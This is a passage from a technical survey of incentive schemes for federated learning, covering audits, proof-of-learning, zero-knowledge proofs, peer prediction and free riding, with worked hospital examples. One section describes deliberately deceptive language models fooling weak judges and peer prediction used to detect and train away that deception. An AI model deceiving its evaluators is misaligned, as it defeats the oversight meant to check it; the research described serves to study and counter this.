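Strangers can evidently train a competent model under such a scheme, but we can't tell from a good final model how much cheating the payments prevented. Hospitals couldn't use the comparison between datasets, because it requires the validator to hand out the training data.

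### Which other evidence to use

The coordinator may also know how busy a hospital's processors were or how difficult its cases are. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out when such evidence belongs in a contract. His *informativeness principle* is that an extra signal has value if and only if it carries information about effort beyond what the result already conveys. Let x be the result, y the extra signal and a the effort. The signal is worthless exactly when the joint probability splits into

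f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x; a),

because effort then affects the probabilities only through x. Once the coordinator knows x, learning y adds nothing.

This follows from the best pay rule, in which pay for an outcome rises with the proportional change in that outcome's probability when effort increases slightly. Pay includes a bonus for outcomes that effort makes more likely and a deduction for the others. If y alters that proportional change, pay should depend on y.

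Adding even a weak test can save the coordinator a lot. With one test that a model passes 70% of the time with effort and 50% without, the coordinator pays a bonus of 10 and expects to spend 7. If it adds a second, independent test of the same quality and pays only when the model passes both, the pass rates fall to 49% and 25%. The bonus then falls to 8.33 and expected pay to 4.08.

A signal can be informative about effort even if effort doesn't influence it. Holmstrom's example is a repairman paid according to how long a machine runs. If a part outside his control causes a breakdown, he should receive more than if a part he maintains had caused it. The difficulty of a hospital's cases is a similar signal, since scoring 80% on hard slides may be better evidence of effort than scoring 85% on easy ones. The coordinator can adjust for difficulty to protect hospitals with unusual patients.

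Holmstrom's result assumes a risk-averse agent and signals that cost nothing to collect. It doesn't measure how much a signal is worth, and it can fail if the coordinator restricts itself to simple schemes such as linear pay. His proof also compares the agent's effort only with slightly different levels, whereas a hospital may be tempted to skip training entirely. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) gives a condition that covers such large deviations. Signals that a participant can fake need more caution, since a participant can keep its processor busy with pointless calculations.

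### A registration fee in federated learning

*A Contract Theory based Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2021) combines a screening menu with a test and a fee. Participants privately know their data quality t, meaning how much of the range of possible inputs their samples cover, and their willingness to make an effort e, between 0 and 1. Each contract specifies a registration fee f, a required test accuracy M and a reward R. A participant receives R if their model reaches M, and otherwise gets nothing and forfeits the fee.

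Tian and colleagues take the pass probability to be t × e and the cost of effort to be ce²/2. The participant's expected utility is therefore

teR − f − ce²/2,

and its best effort is e = tR/c. Better data and a higher reward both lead to more effort.

Their solution sets the reward equal to the full value of a passing model, so the participant bears the full consequences of its effort. The coordinator earns its profit from a fee. With t = 0.8, c = 10 and a value of 10, the participant chooses e = 0.8 and passes with probability 0.64. Its expected reward is 6.4 and it spends 3.2 on effort, so the coordinator can take the whole surplus by charging a fee of 3.2.

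When data quality has several levels, this is right only for the highest one. Lowering the reward for participants with poor data reduces the rent of those with good data, as in any screening menu. In the paper's MNIST experiment, t ranges from 0.79 to 0.835 over ten equally common types. Solving the coordinator's problem under the paper's constraints gives the lowest type a reward about 10% below the model's value. The error would be larger if data quality varied more.

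The coordinator then weights each model by its reward, wᵢ = Rᵢ/(sum of all rewards), instead of by a reported sample count. Tian and colleagues tested this for a single round on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Contract rewards with reward-based weights produced a more accurate model than either contract rewards with equal weights or equal rewards with equal weights.

Here too, simulated participants chose their effort by formula. Those with higher rewards also had more data, from 1,000 samples for the lowest type to 16,000 for the highest on MNIST. The comparison left out ordinary weighting by sample count, which would also have favoured them.

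The experiment shows how hard it is to choose a pass mark. A model that was 93% accurate on its local data scored only 46% on the coordinator's test, because the local data covered a narrower range. Tian and colleagues therefore set the MNIST pass marks between 23% and 41%, on a task where guessing scores about 10%. Marks this low let honest participants pass, but in a later round a free rider could also pass by returning the shared model unchanged. Tian and colleagues suggest raising the mark slightly each round, but this helps only if the mark stays above the shared model's score.

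### Random audits

The coordinator can also check the work itself, and it needn't do so every time. If shirking saves 2 and costs a participant 20 when an audit exposes it, the coordinator must audit at least 10% of the time. The condition is

audit probability × penalty > saving from shirking.

An audit that detects shirking only half the time has to take place twice as often as one that always detects it. Holmstrom observed that with a precise signal and high enough penalties, arbitrarily rare checks would be enough. But a hospital can't lose more than it has, and audits sometimes reject honest work.

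Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, allow for such mistakes. A provider trains a model for a fee R and posts a deposit, of which it loses L if it fails an audit. Honest work pays better if

(d − η)(R + L) > saving + (1 − d)V,

where d is the probability of detecting a deviation, η the probability of rejecting honest work, and V any private benefit from a deviation that goes undetected. If the audit rejects honest work as often as cheating, no penalty will help.

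Su and colleagues calculated costs for a million steps of fine-tuning one part of a four-billion-parameter language model, with five checkers.

| Share of training audited | Extra computing | Required deposit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.1% | $2,436 |
| 5% | 14.3% | $493 |
| 10% | 28.4% | $256 |
| 15% | 42.4% | $181 |

Each deposit is about $24.34 divided by the audited share, plus the checkers' costs, so these figures follow the simple rule, which leaves out false rejections. Including the 0.5% that Su and colleagues allow for false rejections elsewhere would roughly double the deposit at a 1% audit rate.

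Checking a small part of every run can take much less computing than checking a few runs completely. If the coordinator divides a run into 100 stages and checks one at random, a participant that skips a share x of them saves 2x and gets caught with probability x, so any penalty above 2 deters it. Checking one stage takes 1% of the computing needed for training, while auditing one whole run in ten takes 10% and requires a penalty of 20.

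### Replaying the training

Somebody has to rerun a stage of training to check it. In *proof-of-learning*, the participant saves its model at intervals and records the order of the data, the random seeds and the settings. A checker starts from one saved model, repeats the recorded steps and compares the result with the next saved model.

According to *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024), checkers in the original version of proof-of-learning replayed the largest updates, which seemed the most suspicious, and tolerated small discrepancies. Other researchers then built false records that exploited both rules. Zhao and colleagues instead assign the random seeds in advance and check randomly chosen stages of training. They aim to make cheating unprofitable rather than impossible. For a run of E passes over the data, the computation needed for checking,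 relative to training, shrinks in proportion to 1/E if participants post a deposit comparable to the reward, and to (log E)/E if they post none.

*SEDULity* (2025) divides the checking among several verifiers, each of which independently picks random stages to replay. If five verifiers each replay 2 of 100 stages, a participant that skipped 20 stages has a probability of about 0.11 of going undetected.

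Rerunning honest work rarely gives exactly the same result, because different processors round numbers differently. Su and colleagues measured these differences on ten types of graphics processor and reject work only when the difference is larger. In their tests, the check caught every case of four kinds of deviation, including leaving out a tenth of each batch, and rejected no honest work. When they applied limits calibrated on one dataset to another, the false rejection rate reached 1.1%.

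Checkers can shirk too, because when nobody cheats, a checker that approves everything without looking gets the same results as a diligent one. Zhao and colleagues add a scheme that keeps checking worthwhile even then, whereas Su and colleagues assume that most checkers are honest.

Privacy is the main obstacle for hospitals, since a checker needs the training data. *OVIG* makes the data available to its checkers and leaves privacy to future work. A hospital network would need an auditor at each site, or a way to verify training without seeing the patients' images.

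### Proving the training

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a participant show that it carried out a stated computation without revealing its data. The participant publishes fingerprints of its data and starting model, then generates a proof that the result came from that data and model. Checking the proof takes seconds or less, but producing it is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving 3,000 such steps would take four to nine days on the hardware it cites. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports faster proofs using several processors.

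*ZK-HybridFL* (2026) lets participants send their updates immediately and generate the proofs in the background, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computing.

Proving a test result takes less computation than proving the training behind it. Liang and colleagues prove test results for language models, using an amount of computation that doesn't depend on the length of the training run. In *ZKP-FedEval* (2025), participants prove that the model's loss on their own data is below a threshold.

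Trusted hardware is a chip that runs code in a sealed area and certifies the result. It avoids these proofs but requires trust in the manufacturer. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) found that training language models entirely inside such hardware was 6.3 to 8.7 times as expensive. Its method therefore trains on an ordinary graphics processor and uses the trusted chip to recheck a chosen share of the steps.

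| Method | Reported cost | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of random stretches (Su and colleagues) | 14.3% extra computing with 5% audited | The sampled steps followed the agreed procedure | Unsampled steps, data quality |
| Proof of every step (*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*) | 17–31 seconds per step | Every step used the data and model that the participant committed to | Data quality |
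| Proof of every step (system reviewed by Xia and colleagues) | 122–249 seconds per step for 3–13 billion parameters | The same | Data quality |
| Proof of a test result (Liang and colleagues) | 41–59 seconds for 1.1–1.5 billion parameters, 131 for 13 billion, main operations only | A fixed model achieves the stated score on the auditor's cases | How much training took place, and on what data |
| Proof of loss on own data (*ZKP-FedEval*) | 0.4–0.5 seconds on MNIST | The loss is below the threshold on the participant's data | Whether those data are representative |

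Like a certificate of local accuracy, these methods can't show that the training data were good. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* ties its proofs to a record of where the data came from, but the labels can be wrong even when the record is genuine. A held-out test can expose the damage from wrong labels, though it can't distinguish bad data from low effort. For six hospitals, a modest bonus for test performance and an on-site auditor who replays one or two random stages would address both bad data and low effort, and would cost far less than proving every step.

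## Paying for accuracy without a trusted test set

A test set needs labels that the coordinator trusts, and sometimes nobody has them. The disease may be new, or every pathologist who could label the images may work for one of the participating hospitals. If a hospital works carefully, its results should be close to what the other hospitals' results predict, so the coordinator can instead pay each hospital based on how close it comes to that prediction. In the best case, this costs no more than it would if the coordinator could observe the hospitals' work directly. But hospitals that agree on an answer in advance can get paid without doing the work.

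### A payment based on everyone else's data

Cai, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2018), in *Optimum Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources*, derived such a payment for statistical estimation. Each participant reports a value y for a point that the coordinator has chosen. The report equals the true value plus a random error, which averages zero and has variance σ²(e). More effort e lowers the variance, but each extra unit lowers it by less. The coordinator never learns the true value, so it pays

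c − d(y − ŷ)²,

where ŷ is a prediction of the true value from everyone else's data. The participant's own report plays no part in ŷ, so it can't move its own target. The coordinator uses d to set the participant's effort and c to make taking part worthwhile. The derivation goes like this:

1. The gap y − ŷ is the participant's own error minus the error in the prediction. The two errors are independent and average zero, so the squared gap averages σ²(e) + g, where g is the variance of the prediction.
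2. If we measure effort by its cost, the participant's expected utility is c − dσ²(e) − dg − e.
3. The other participants' efforts affect only g, and the term dg doesn't change with e. The participant's best effort is therefore the same whatever the others do, which makes it a dominant strategy. It is also unique, because effort has diminishing returns.
4. At the best effort, one more unit costs as much as it saves in deductions. The coordinator gets the effort it wants by setting d to 1 divided by the rate at which variance falls at that effort.
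5. Finally, the coordinator sets c = d(σ²(e) + g) + e, using the efforts it has asked for. The expected payment is then exactly e.

The coordinator does as well as if it could dictate everyone's effort and reimburse only the cost of that effort, and no participant earns an information rent.

### Four hospitals estimating one number

Suppose four hospitals estimate the same number, such as the average time a tumour takes to double in size. Effort e gives a variance of 1/e, as it would if each hospital averaged more patients' records. The coordinator takes the mean of the four reports, so with equal efforts its error has variance 1/(4e). Effort and payments are in thousands of euros, and the coordinator counts each thousand it pays as 0.01 of squared error. It therefore minimises

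1/(4e) + 0.01 × 4e,

which gives e = 2.5.

Since 1/e falls at the rate 1/e², the coordinator sets d = e² = 6.25. The variance is 0.4 for each report and about 0.133 for the mean of three, so c = 6.25 × (0.4 + 0.133) + 2.5, or about 5.83. If the other three do as asked, a hospital's expected gain simplifies to −(e − 2.5)²/e, which is zero at e = 2.5 and negative everywhere else.

| Effort | Variance of report | Expected payment | Expected gain |
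|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.25 | −2.25 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 1.88 | −0.13 |
| 2.5 | 0.40 | 2.50 | 0.00 |
| 4.0 | 0.25 | 3.44 | −0.56 |

A hospital that drops to e = 1 saves 1.5 in effort but loses 3.75 in expected pay, so it ends up 2.25 worse off.

The other hospitals' efforts affect a hospital's income but not its choice of effort. If the other three all drop to e = 1, their mean becomes a poorer prediction, and the fourth hospital expects to lose 1.25 even at its best effort of 2.5. It would have done better to stay out, so a hospital needs some confidence in the others before it signs.

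In this example, the coordinator wants a total effort of 10, however many hospitals share it. More hospitals means lower stakes for each. With two, d is 25 and c is 15, while with ten, d is 1 and c is 2.11. With only one hospital, the scheme fails because there is no other hospital's data to predict its report from.

The result covers any estimator whose expected error depends on the reports only through their variances. This includes linear and polynomial regression, but neural networks have no formula for expected error in terms of those variances. Choosing the best participants and points can be computationally intractable, but Cai and colleagues show that the payments work just as well with an approximate solution, which is not generally true of VCG payments.

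### Agreeing on an answer in advance

Suppose the four hospitals agree to report the number 7 without looking at any records. Every gap is zero, so each hospital collects the full 5.83 and spends nothing. The coordinator pays 23.33 instead of the expected 10 and learns nothing about their records.

The theorem excludes this by assumption, because participants in the model choose only how hard to work, not what to report. Once they can choose their reports, everyone reporting 7 is a Nash equilibrium. If three hospitals report 7, the fourth can't do better than reporting 7 too.

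The hospitals don't need to conspire if there is an obvious answer they can all report, such as last year's published estimate or, in federated learning, the shared model the coordinator has just sent out. One hospital can also profit alone if it has a decent guess. In the example, any free guess with a mean squared error below 0.8 earns a positive amount on average, provided its error is unrelated to the others'. A guess with an error of 0.6 earns 1.25, while honest work only breaks even.

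*Distributed Estimation in the Presence of Strategic Data Sources* (Chen, Ghavidel and colleagues, 2019) lets participants misreport as well as shirk. Each participant submits a measurement and a best estimate, which combines the measurement with what everybody knew beforehand. The coordinator pays each participant more the closer their estimate is to another participant's measurement. An honest estimate is the best forecast of that measurement, so making an effort and reporting honestly is a Nash equilibrium, though no longer a dominant strategy. Expected pay in this equilibrium again equals the cost of effort. A participant's own measurement affects only somebody else's pay, so they can distort it as a favour without reducing their own pay.

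A single participant known to be honest changes this, because comparing everyone with that participant makes effort and honesty strictly dominant. In the example, comparing each hospital with one trusted measurement of variance 0.4 raises c to 7.5 and leaves expected pay at 2.5. The hospitals that agreed on 7 now profit only if the true value lies within about 0.89 of 7. One trusted measurement is in effect a very small test set, so a coordinator that can afford one should probably buy it.

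Cai and colleagues' payment has three other requirements:

- **Known effort and accuracy.** The coordinator must know how effort affects each participant's variance. If a hospital's variance is really 0.5/e instead of 1/e, it works less than the coordinator intended, still delivers a better report and keeps 1.46. If its variance is 2/e, it expects to lose 2.07 and refuses. Skilled hospitals therefore have a reason to understate their skill, and learning the true functions over many rounds brings problems of its own.
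- **Independent errors.** If all four hospitals use the same badly calibrated scanner, the shared error cancels out of y − ŷ. The payments don't punish it, and the coordinator's estimate is still wrong.
- **Negative payments.** If errors follow a normal distribution, an honest hospital owes the coordinator money about 19% of the time. Its pay averages 2.5 with a standard deviation of about 4.7, which is a lot of risk for work that only breaks even.

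### Subtracting the agreement that takes no work

*Peer prediction* means paying people according to how their reports relate to other people's. Early versions compared answers to a single question, while later ones use many questions so that the coordinator can estimate how often two participants would agree if neither looked at the questions.

The simplest version is called correlated agreement. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) describes it for two people who answer yes-or-no questions. For each question, they gain one point if their answers to it match and lose one point if one person's answer to it matches the other's answer to a different question.

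Suppose two hospitals label tissue patches, and each is right 90% of the time, with independent errors.

| Patches with cancer | Reports | Agreement on same patch | Agreement on different patches | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Both honest | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 10% | Both honest | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| 10% | One honest, one always "healthy" | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 10% | Both always "healthy" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

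When cancer is rare, a hospital that always answers "healthy" agrees with an honest hospital exactly as often as a second honest hospital would. If hospitals were paid for agreement alone, the one that always answers "healthy" would earn as much as the second honest hospital, and two hospitals that both did this would earn even more. Subtracting how often their answers agree across different patches reduces the payment for any constant answer to zero.

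The coordinator must pay more per point when cancer is rare, because honest work then adds less to the score. If labelling costs a hospital 2, the coordinator must pay at least 6.25 per point in the balanced case and 17.4 in the unbalanced one. At these minimum prices, the hospital's expected pay is 2 in both cases.

Correlated agreement removes the gain from constant answers, but constant answers remain an equilibrium. If one hospital always says "healthy", the other scores zero on average whatever it does, so it has no reason to work. Feng and colleagues show that the two-person version has three kinds of equilibrium: both are honest, both swap the two labels, or both give uninformative answers. Swapping pays as much as honesty, but a coordinator that knows which label is more common can detect the swap.

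The analysis assumes that each participant uses the same strategy for every question. Two hospitals could agree to answer "cancer" on odd-numbered patches and "healthy" on even-numbered ones. Their answers would always match on the same patch but only half the time on different ones, so they would score 0.5, well above the 0.32 for honest answers. If the coordinator always used the preceding patch for the comparison, they would score a perfect 1. Shuffling the patches separately for each hospital prevents this trick, but it doesn't stop the hospitals from basing their answers on something easy to see, such as how dark the image is.

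Feng and colleagues also prove that no mechanism of this kind, with payments based on a fixed number of recent answers, leads every pair of sensible learners to honesty. A learner is sensible here if, in the long run, no single fixed strategy would have earned it more on average. Their counterexample is a pair that agrees on a sequence of answers as soon as the coordinator announces the rules. For a narrower family of learners, which respond only to the total reward each strategy has earned, they prove that correlated agreement leads either both learners to honesty or both to swapping.

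The evidence from human subjects is mixed. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) had people play a repeated online game under an earlier form of peer prediction. Players learned to coordinate on uninformative answers, whereas most players were honest when their pay didn't depend on peer prediction. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*, John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) had a better result with a related scoring rule. In their survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, it raised the share who admitted to bad research practices, especially the less defensible ones. But the respondents answered only once and couldn't learn what the others were doing, so hospitals that train together for many rounds look more like the players in the game.

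### Comparing models by their predictions

To use peer prediction in federated learning, the coordinator has to decide what counts as a question. In *Incentives for Federated Learning*, Liu and Wei (2020) use images as the questions. The coordinator runs every participant's model on a set of images, with or without labels. It scores each model's answers by correlated agreement with the true labels or, if it has none, with the answers of another participant's model. Liu and Wei prove that submitting one's true model is an equilibrium in both cases.

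With more than two classes, different answers may be correlated, such as two neighbouring tumour grades, so the general rule counts two answers as agreeing if they occur together more often than they would by chance. The coordinator needs to know only which pairs these are, not how strong the correlation is. With two classes, it can count just identical answers as agreeing, provided that each model's false-positive and false-negative rates add up to less than 1 and the models' errors are independent.

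Liu and Wei prove that the score favours the more accurate model when there are two equally common classes. If the comparison is with a peer, the proof again assumes independent errors. When one class is more common, the less accurate model can score higher. Suppose that 10% of patches show cancer and the coordinator has the true labels. A model that misses half the cancers and raises false alarms on 2% of healthy patches is 93.2% accurate and scores 0.086. One that misses a fifth of the cancers and raises false alarms on 15% of healthy patches is 84.5% accurate but scores 0.117. A hospital might well prefer the second model, but a coordinator that wants plain accuracy would be rewarding the wrong model.

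Liu and Wei also calculate how large a share of the participants can be saboteurs before honesty stops being the best choice. The limit is half if the honest participants' models are as good as any model could be, and lower if their models are weaker. For example, it is 40% if the two error rates add up to 0.1 for the best possible model and 0.4 for the honest participants' models.

Liu and Wei ran experiments with two models, each trained on 25,000 images. The models were 99.4% and 99.7% accurate on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 62.5% and 76.9% accurate on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Liu and Wei then changed up to half of each model's answers at random and scored the models on 10,000 test images. In most settings, the scores fell steadily as the share of changed answers rose, whether answers were compared with true labels or with the other model's answers. Without labels, the scores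 became erratic when more than 35% of answers were wrong and the errors fell on easily confused classes. When Liu and Wei added an attacker who corrupted 30% of the reference answers, the scores still fell steadily on MNIST but fluctuated on CIFAR-10.

These tests show that the score detects random errors added to a finished model, but not that it detects a participant who trained less. Late in training, a hospital that returns the shared model unchanged would score well without doing any work, just as it would on a raw accuracy test.

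Liu and Wei's market version deals with part of this problem. Participants submit models in turn, and each earns its model's score minus the previous model's score. Resubmitting the previous model therefore earns nothing, and the coordinator's total payment depends only on the first and last scores. Without true labels, however, the coordinator needs reference answers from people who take no part in the market.

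### Comparing the updates themselves

*Data-Free Evaluation of User Contributions in Federated Learning* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) scores participants without using any images. It treats each parameter of the network as a question, and a participant's answer is how much its training changed that parameter. A hospital that returns the shared model unchanged gives the same answer, zero, for every parameter, so its average score is zero.

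Their method, pairwise correlated agreement, works as follows:

1. The coordinator rounds every change to one of h levels.
2. For each pair of participants, it counts how often each combination of levels occurs on the same parameter and compares this with what chance would produce.
3. A participant earns a point when its level and its peer's level on the same parameter form a combination that is more common than chance. It loses a point when their levels on two different parameters do so.
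4. The coordinator averages the result over many parameters and several peers.

The coordinator also splits the parameters into two halves and uses the combinations it finds in one half to score the other. Otherwise, a participant could report a strange value once, and the resulting combination would look more common than chance simply because it had occurred.

Lv and colleagues use the scores to weight participants' updates, instead of self-reported sample counts. In their MNIST experiment, 100 users each held 600 images, mostly of one or two digits, and 20 users took part in each round. Ordinary averaging gave every user a weight of 0.05. When up to 20% of users were free riders who sent random numbers, the method reduced their weight to almost nothing. When 50% were free riders, their weight was higher but still below 0.05. With no free riders, the method reached 94.2% accuracy after 100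 rounds, compared with 94.6% for ordinary averaging.

Lv and colleagues also tested their method on a month of click records from the shopping platform Taobao. Free riders received no weight when they made up 30% of users or less, and about half an honest user's weight when they made up 50%. With only honest users, the method predicted clicks better than ordinary averaging did. They suspect that many real click records, such as accidental taps, are useless, which would make the number of records a poor guide to their value.

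Free riders who submit random numbers are the easiest to detect, though. The experiments didn't include free riders who resubmit the previous round's change in the shared model, which probably resembles what honest users are about to send.

The theory also assumes that the changes to different parameters are independent draws from one distribution. Lv and colleagues tested two randomly chosen parameters and found no significant relationship or difference between them, which is weak evidence about a network with many thousands of parameters. Their theorem limits what a dishonest user can gain, but the limit is small only if there are enough parameters. If we take the unspecified constant in the formula as 1, limiting the gain to 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 173,000 parameters at the eight levels they used for MNIST, more than the 159,010 in their MNIST network. At the 256 levels they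 used for Taobao, the same guarantee takes about 177 million.

Finally, the theorem counts only the reward, not the cost of training, so a coordinator would still have to work out how much to pay per point, as in the labelling example.

### Language models that predict one another

Evaluators of language models face a similar problem, because a strong model may give persuasive false answers that a weaker judge can't catch. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train such models.

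Several models answer the same question. A separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer, first without help and then after reading another model's answer. The second model's score is

log(probability after reading its answer) − log(probability before).

If a model's answer raises the expert's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the model scores 0.92. If the answer misleads the expert and lowers the probability to 0.1, the model scores −0.69. The models take turns helping the expert and being predicted, while the experts only predict. When all models and experts start from the same beliefs, answering honestly is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher payoff.

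The expert can be very weak because it only has to detect that one answer makes another more likely, not find the right answer. In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive. They sorted its answers by peer prediction score and trained it to prefer the high-scoring ones. This restored most of its lost truthfulness, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

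In one set of evaluations, a model acting as an ordinary judge did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction became more resistant to deception as this size gap grew, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert.

The theorem concerns whether models report what they believe, and those beliefs can be wrong. Models that learned the same misconception from the same training data would predict one another's answers very well. The training experiment used four copies of one model, which are more likely to share mistakes than models from different developers. The protection against empty answers also depends on whether the expert expects them. If every model always gives the same stock reply but the expert doesn't expect it, seeing the reply once will make the expert rate it as more likely the next time,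 and the models will score points for it.

### Honest hospitals with unusual patients

All of these methods can mistake unusual data for poor work. In the four-hospital example, if the true average at one hospital is 0.5 higher because its patients are older, its honest report costs it an extra 6.25 × 0.5² = 1.56 on average. The other three hospitals each lose about 0.17 because its data also shift the predictions for them.

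The hospital might leave, or it might subtract 0.5 from its report, which would recover the 1.56 and remove the only evidence that its patients differ. Raising its c by 1.56 would persuade it to stay but wouldn't stop it from adjusting its report, because it would still gain 1.56 from the adjustment.

If the coordinator knows what makes the patients different, it can include that in the prediction. A regression on age would predict a higher value for the hospital with older patients, and the penalty would disappear. This requires other hospitals to have enough older patients to estimate the effect of age. If only one hospital treats children, the coordinator can't predict that hospital's results from the others' data.

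Lv and colleagues address this by estimating the relationship separately for each pair of participants. If one hospital's large parameter changes usually go with another's moderate ones, the method learns this pattern and rewards it, without requiring the changes to match. A hospital whose data have little in common with anyone else's would still score close to zero. The MNIST users had very different data, and overall accuracy barely fell. But Lv and colleagues report average weights for free riders and for users who added noise, so the results don't show whether some honest users with rare digits lost most of their influence.

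Qiu and colleagues instead rely on having many participants and experts. They prove that honesty is then approximately an equilibrium even when participants start from different beliefs, provided that those beliefs come from one population. For example, if there are four possible answers and the terms that measure disagreement add up to 2, their formula requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts to ensure, with 95% confidence, that nobody gains more than 0.1 by lying. That many participants would be feasible for a platform with thousands of phones, but not for a group of six hospitals.

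For a small network, the safest course is probably to find out which hospitals treat unusual patients before training starts, from records or a site visit, and to compare each hospital only with others that treat similar patients. A hospital whose patients are unlike those of any other needs a different check, such as an on-site audit.

### When several coordinators buy the same data

A hospital can sell the same estimate to several coordinators, since copying it costs nothing. *Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources in Competitive Settings* (Westenbroek, Dong and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens when each coordinator uses Cai and colleagues' payment.

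The hospital's effort depends on the sum of the d terms offered to it. In the example, e is the square root of that sum, so two coordinators that each offer d = 3.125 get the same effort of 2.5 as one that offers 6.25. Both coordinators receive equally good data, whatever each contributes. The c terms determine who pays, and many splits are stable, including one in which a single coordinator pays for everything.

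Competition also pushes effort too high. When one coordinator raises its d, a hospital's data improve, which makes the predictions for the other hospitals more accurate and reduces the deductions in the rival coordinators' contracts. The rivals then pay the hospitals more, so the first coordinator can lower its own c. Every coordinator therefore has an incentive to raise its d. Westenbroek, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Competitive Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources*, extend the analysis to a wide range of relationships between effort and accuracy, and find that the outcome is inefficient whenever one hospital's data help to predict another's.

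Their equations show what happens to the four hospitals when each coordinator has the same goals as the original one and doesn't care how well the others do. With two coordinators, each hospital's effort rises to 4.33, although 3.54 would be best for everyone together. With three, it rises to 7.5, although 4.33 would be best. With four, there is no equilibrium, because each coordinator always wants to raise its d further in response to the others. An upper limit on effort restores an equilibrium but doesn't settle who pays. The coordinators could avoid both problems by offering the hospitals one joint contract and agreeing in advance on how to divide the bill.

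## Rewarding participants with the model instead of money

A coordinator without money can reward participants with the trained model. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) points out that a model can be copied at no additional cost, so giving one participant a copy takes nothing away from the others. But if everyone gets the same copy regardless of contribution, most participants do best by contributing little or nothing.

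### Why a free model leads to free riding

Suppose each participant's loss is

100/(total data) + own data.

The first term is the error of the shared model, which shrinks as the pool of data grows. The second is what the participant spends on collecting and processing its own data. A participant working alone minimises 100/m + m, so it uses 10 units of data and has a loss of 20.

Now suppose four others supply 40 units between them. The fifth participant's first unit would lower the error by only about 0.06 and cost 1. Its best choice is therefore to supply nothing, for a loss of 2.5, compared with 12 if it supplied its usual 10 units.

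The other four can reason in the same way, so the total doesn't stay at 40 units. A participant adds data only while one more unit lowers the error by at least 1. Since the error falls at the rate 100/M² when the total is M, everyone stops at M = 10. Five participants together supply as much as one would alone. If they counted the benefit to all five, they would continue until 500/M² = 1, which gives about 22.4 units.

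| What the five participants do | Data each | Loss each |
|---|---|---|
| Train separately | 10 | 20.0 |
| Share the model freely and split the 10 units equally | 2 | 12.0 |
| Minimise their combined loss | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| Share the model, each supplying what it would use alone | 10 | 12.0 |

In the last row, the five participants collect 50 units and are no better off than if they free ride. More data always improves the model, but each unit beyond 22.4 costs them more to collect than they gain from it.

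Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022) prove in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* that, under free sharing, only the participant with the lowest cost contributes when costs differ. Their example is a law requiring self-driving car developers to share their driving data. Each developer could cut its own collection, and the shared pool would be no larger than the largest collection any one of them would have made alone. If the problem is too expensive for any single developer to attempt, free sharing produces no data.

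### Dividing a joint product

Sharing money instead of a model has the same weakness. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studies teams that divide their joint output among their members. When nobody can see who contributed what, a rule that always divides the whole output, and so balances the budget, generally can't make efficient effort an equilibrium.

To see why, suppose a team of five is working efficiently, so that any member could save about €100 of effort by producing €100 less. The five shares together fall by €100 no matter who slacks. At least one member's share must therefore fall by €20 or less, and that member gains about €80 or more by slacking.

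Border's lecture notes on the theorem, *Moral hazard in teams*, also give a version that uses slopes. Efficient effort requires each member's share to rise by €1 for every extra €1 of product, a slope of 1, but the members' slopes can only add up to 1. He warns that this rules out only smooth sharing rules. The €100 argument also covers rules with jumps.

Holmstrom's remedy is to bring in an outsider, so that the team members' shares don't always have to add up to the whole product. For example, the team could divide the product if it reaches the efficient level, while the outsider keeps all of it otherwise. A coordinator that controls access to the model can do much the same without money, because it can withhold a copy from a participant without having to give it to anyone else.

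Balanced payments can work if the coordinator sees each contribution. In the example with five participants, each could receive 0.8 per unit supplied, with the other four paying 0.2 each. A unit then costs its supplier a net 0.2, and the total settles at 22.4. Each participant's loss is 8.9, regardless of who supplies the data. *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (Maleki, Raghavan and Yousefian, 2026) cites earlier work in which balanced payments lead participants to the equilibrium that is best for the group.

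### A better model for a bigger contribution

Karimireddy and colleagues replace payments with *accuracy shaping*, in which the coordinator returns a more accurate model to participants who contribute more. In their setting, participants send samples to the coordinator, so it can count them, and all samples are equally useful.

They assume that m samples give an accuracy of

a(m) = a₀ − 2√(k/m),

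where a₀ is the best attainable accuracy and k measures how hard the problem is. Below zero, the formula counts as zero. A participant's utility is its accuracy minus cm, where c is the cost of a sample in units of accuracy. Working alone, it collects m* = k^(1/3)/c^(2/3) samples and gets a utility of a₀ − 3(kc)^(1/3).

Suppose a₀ = 0.95, k = 64, and collecting 1,000 samples lowers a participant's utility as much as losing 0.8 percentage points of accuracy would. A participant working alone then collects 10,000 samples, reaches 79% accuracy and has a utility of 0.71.

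Two limits printed in the paper don't follow from this accuracy function. A model becomes useful at 4k/a₀² samples, or 284 here, but the paper gives 4a₀²/k, which is only 0.06. The highest cost at which a participant working alone would train a model is a₀³/(27k), one ninth of the printed a₀³/(3k).

If the coordinator knows c, the curve that collects the most data has three parts:

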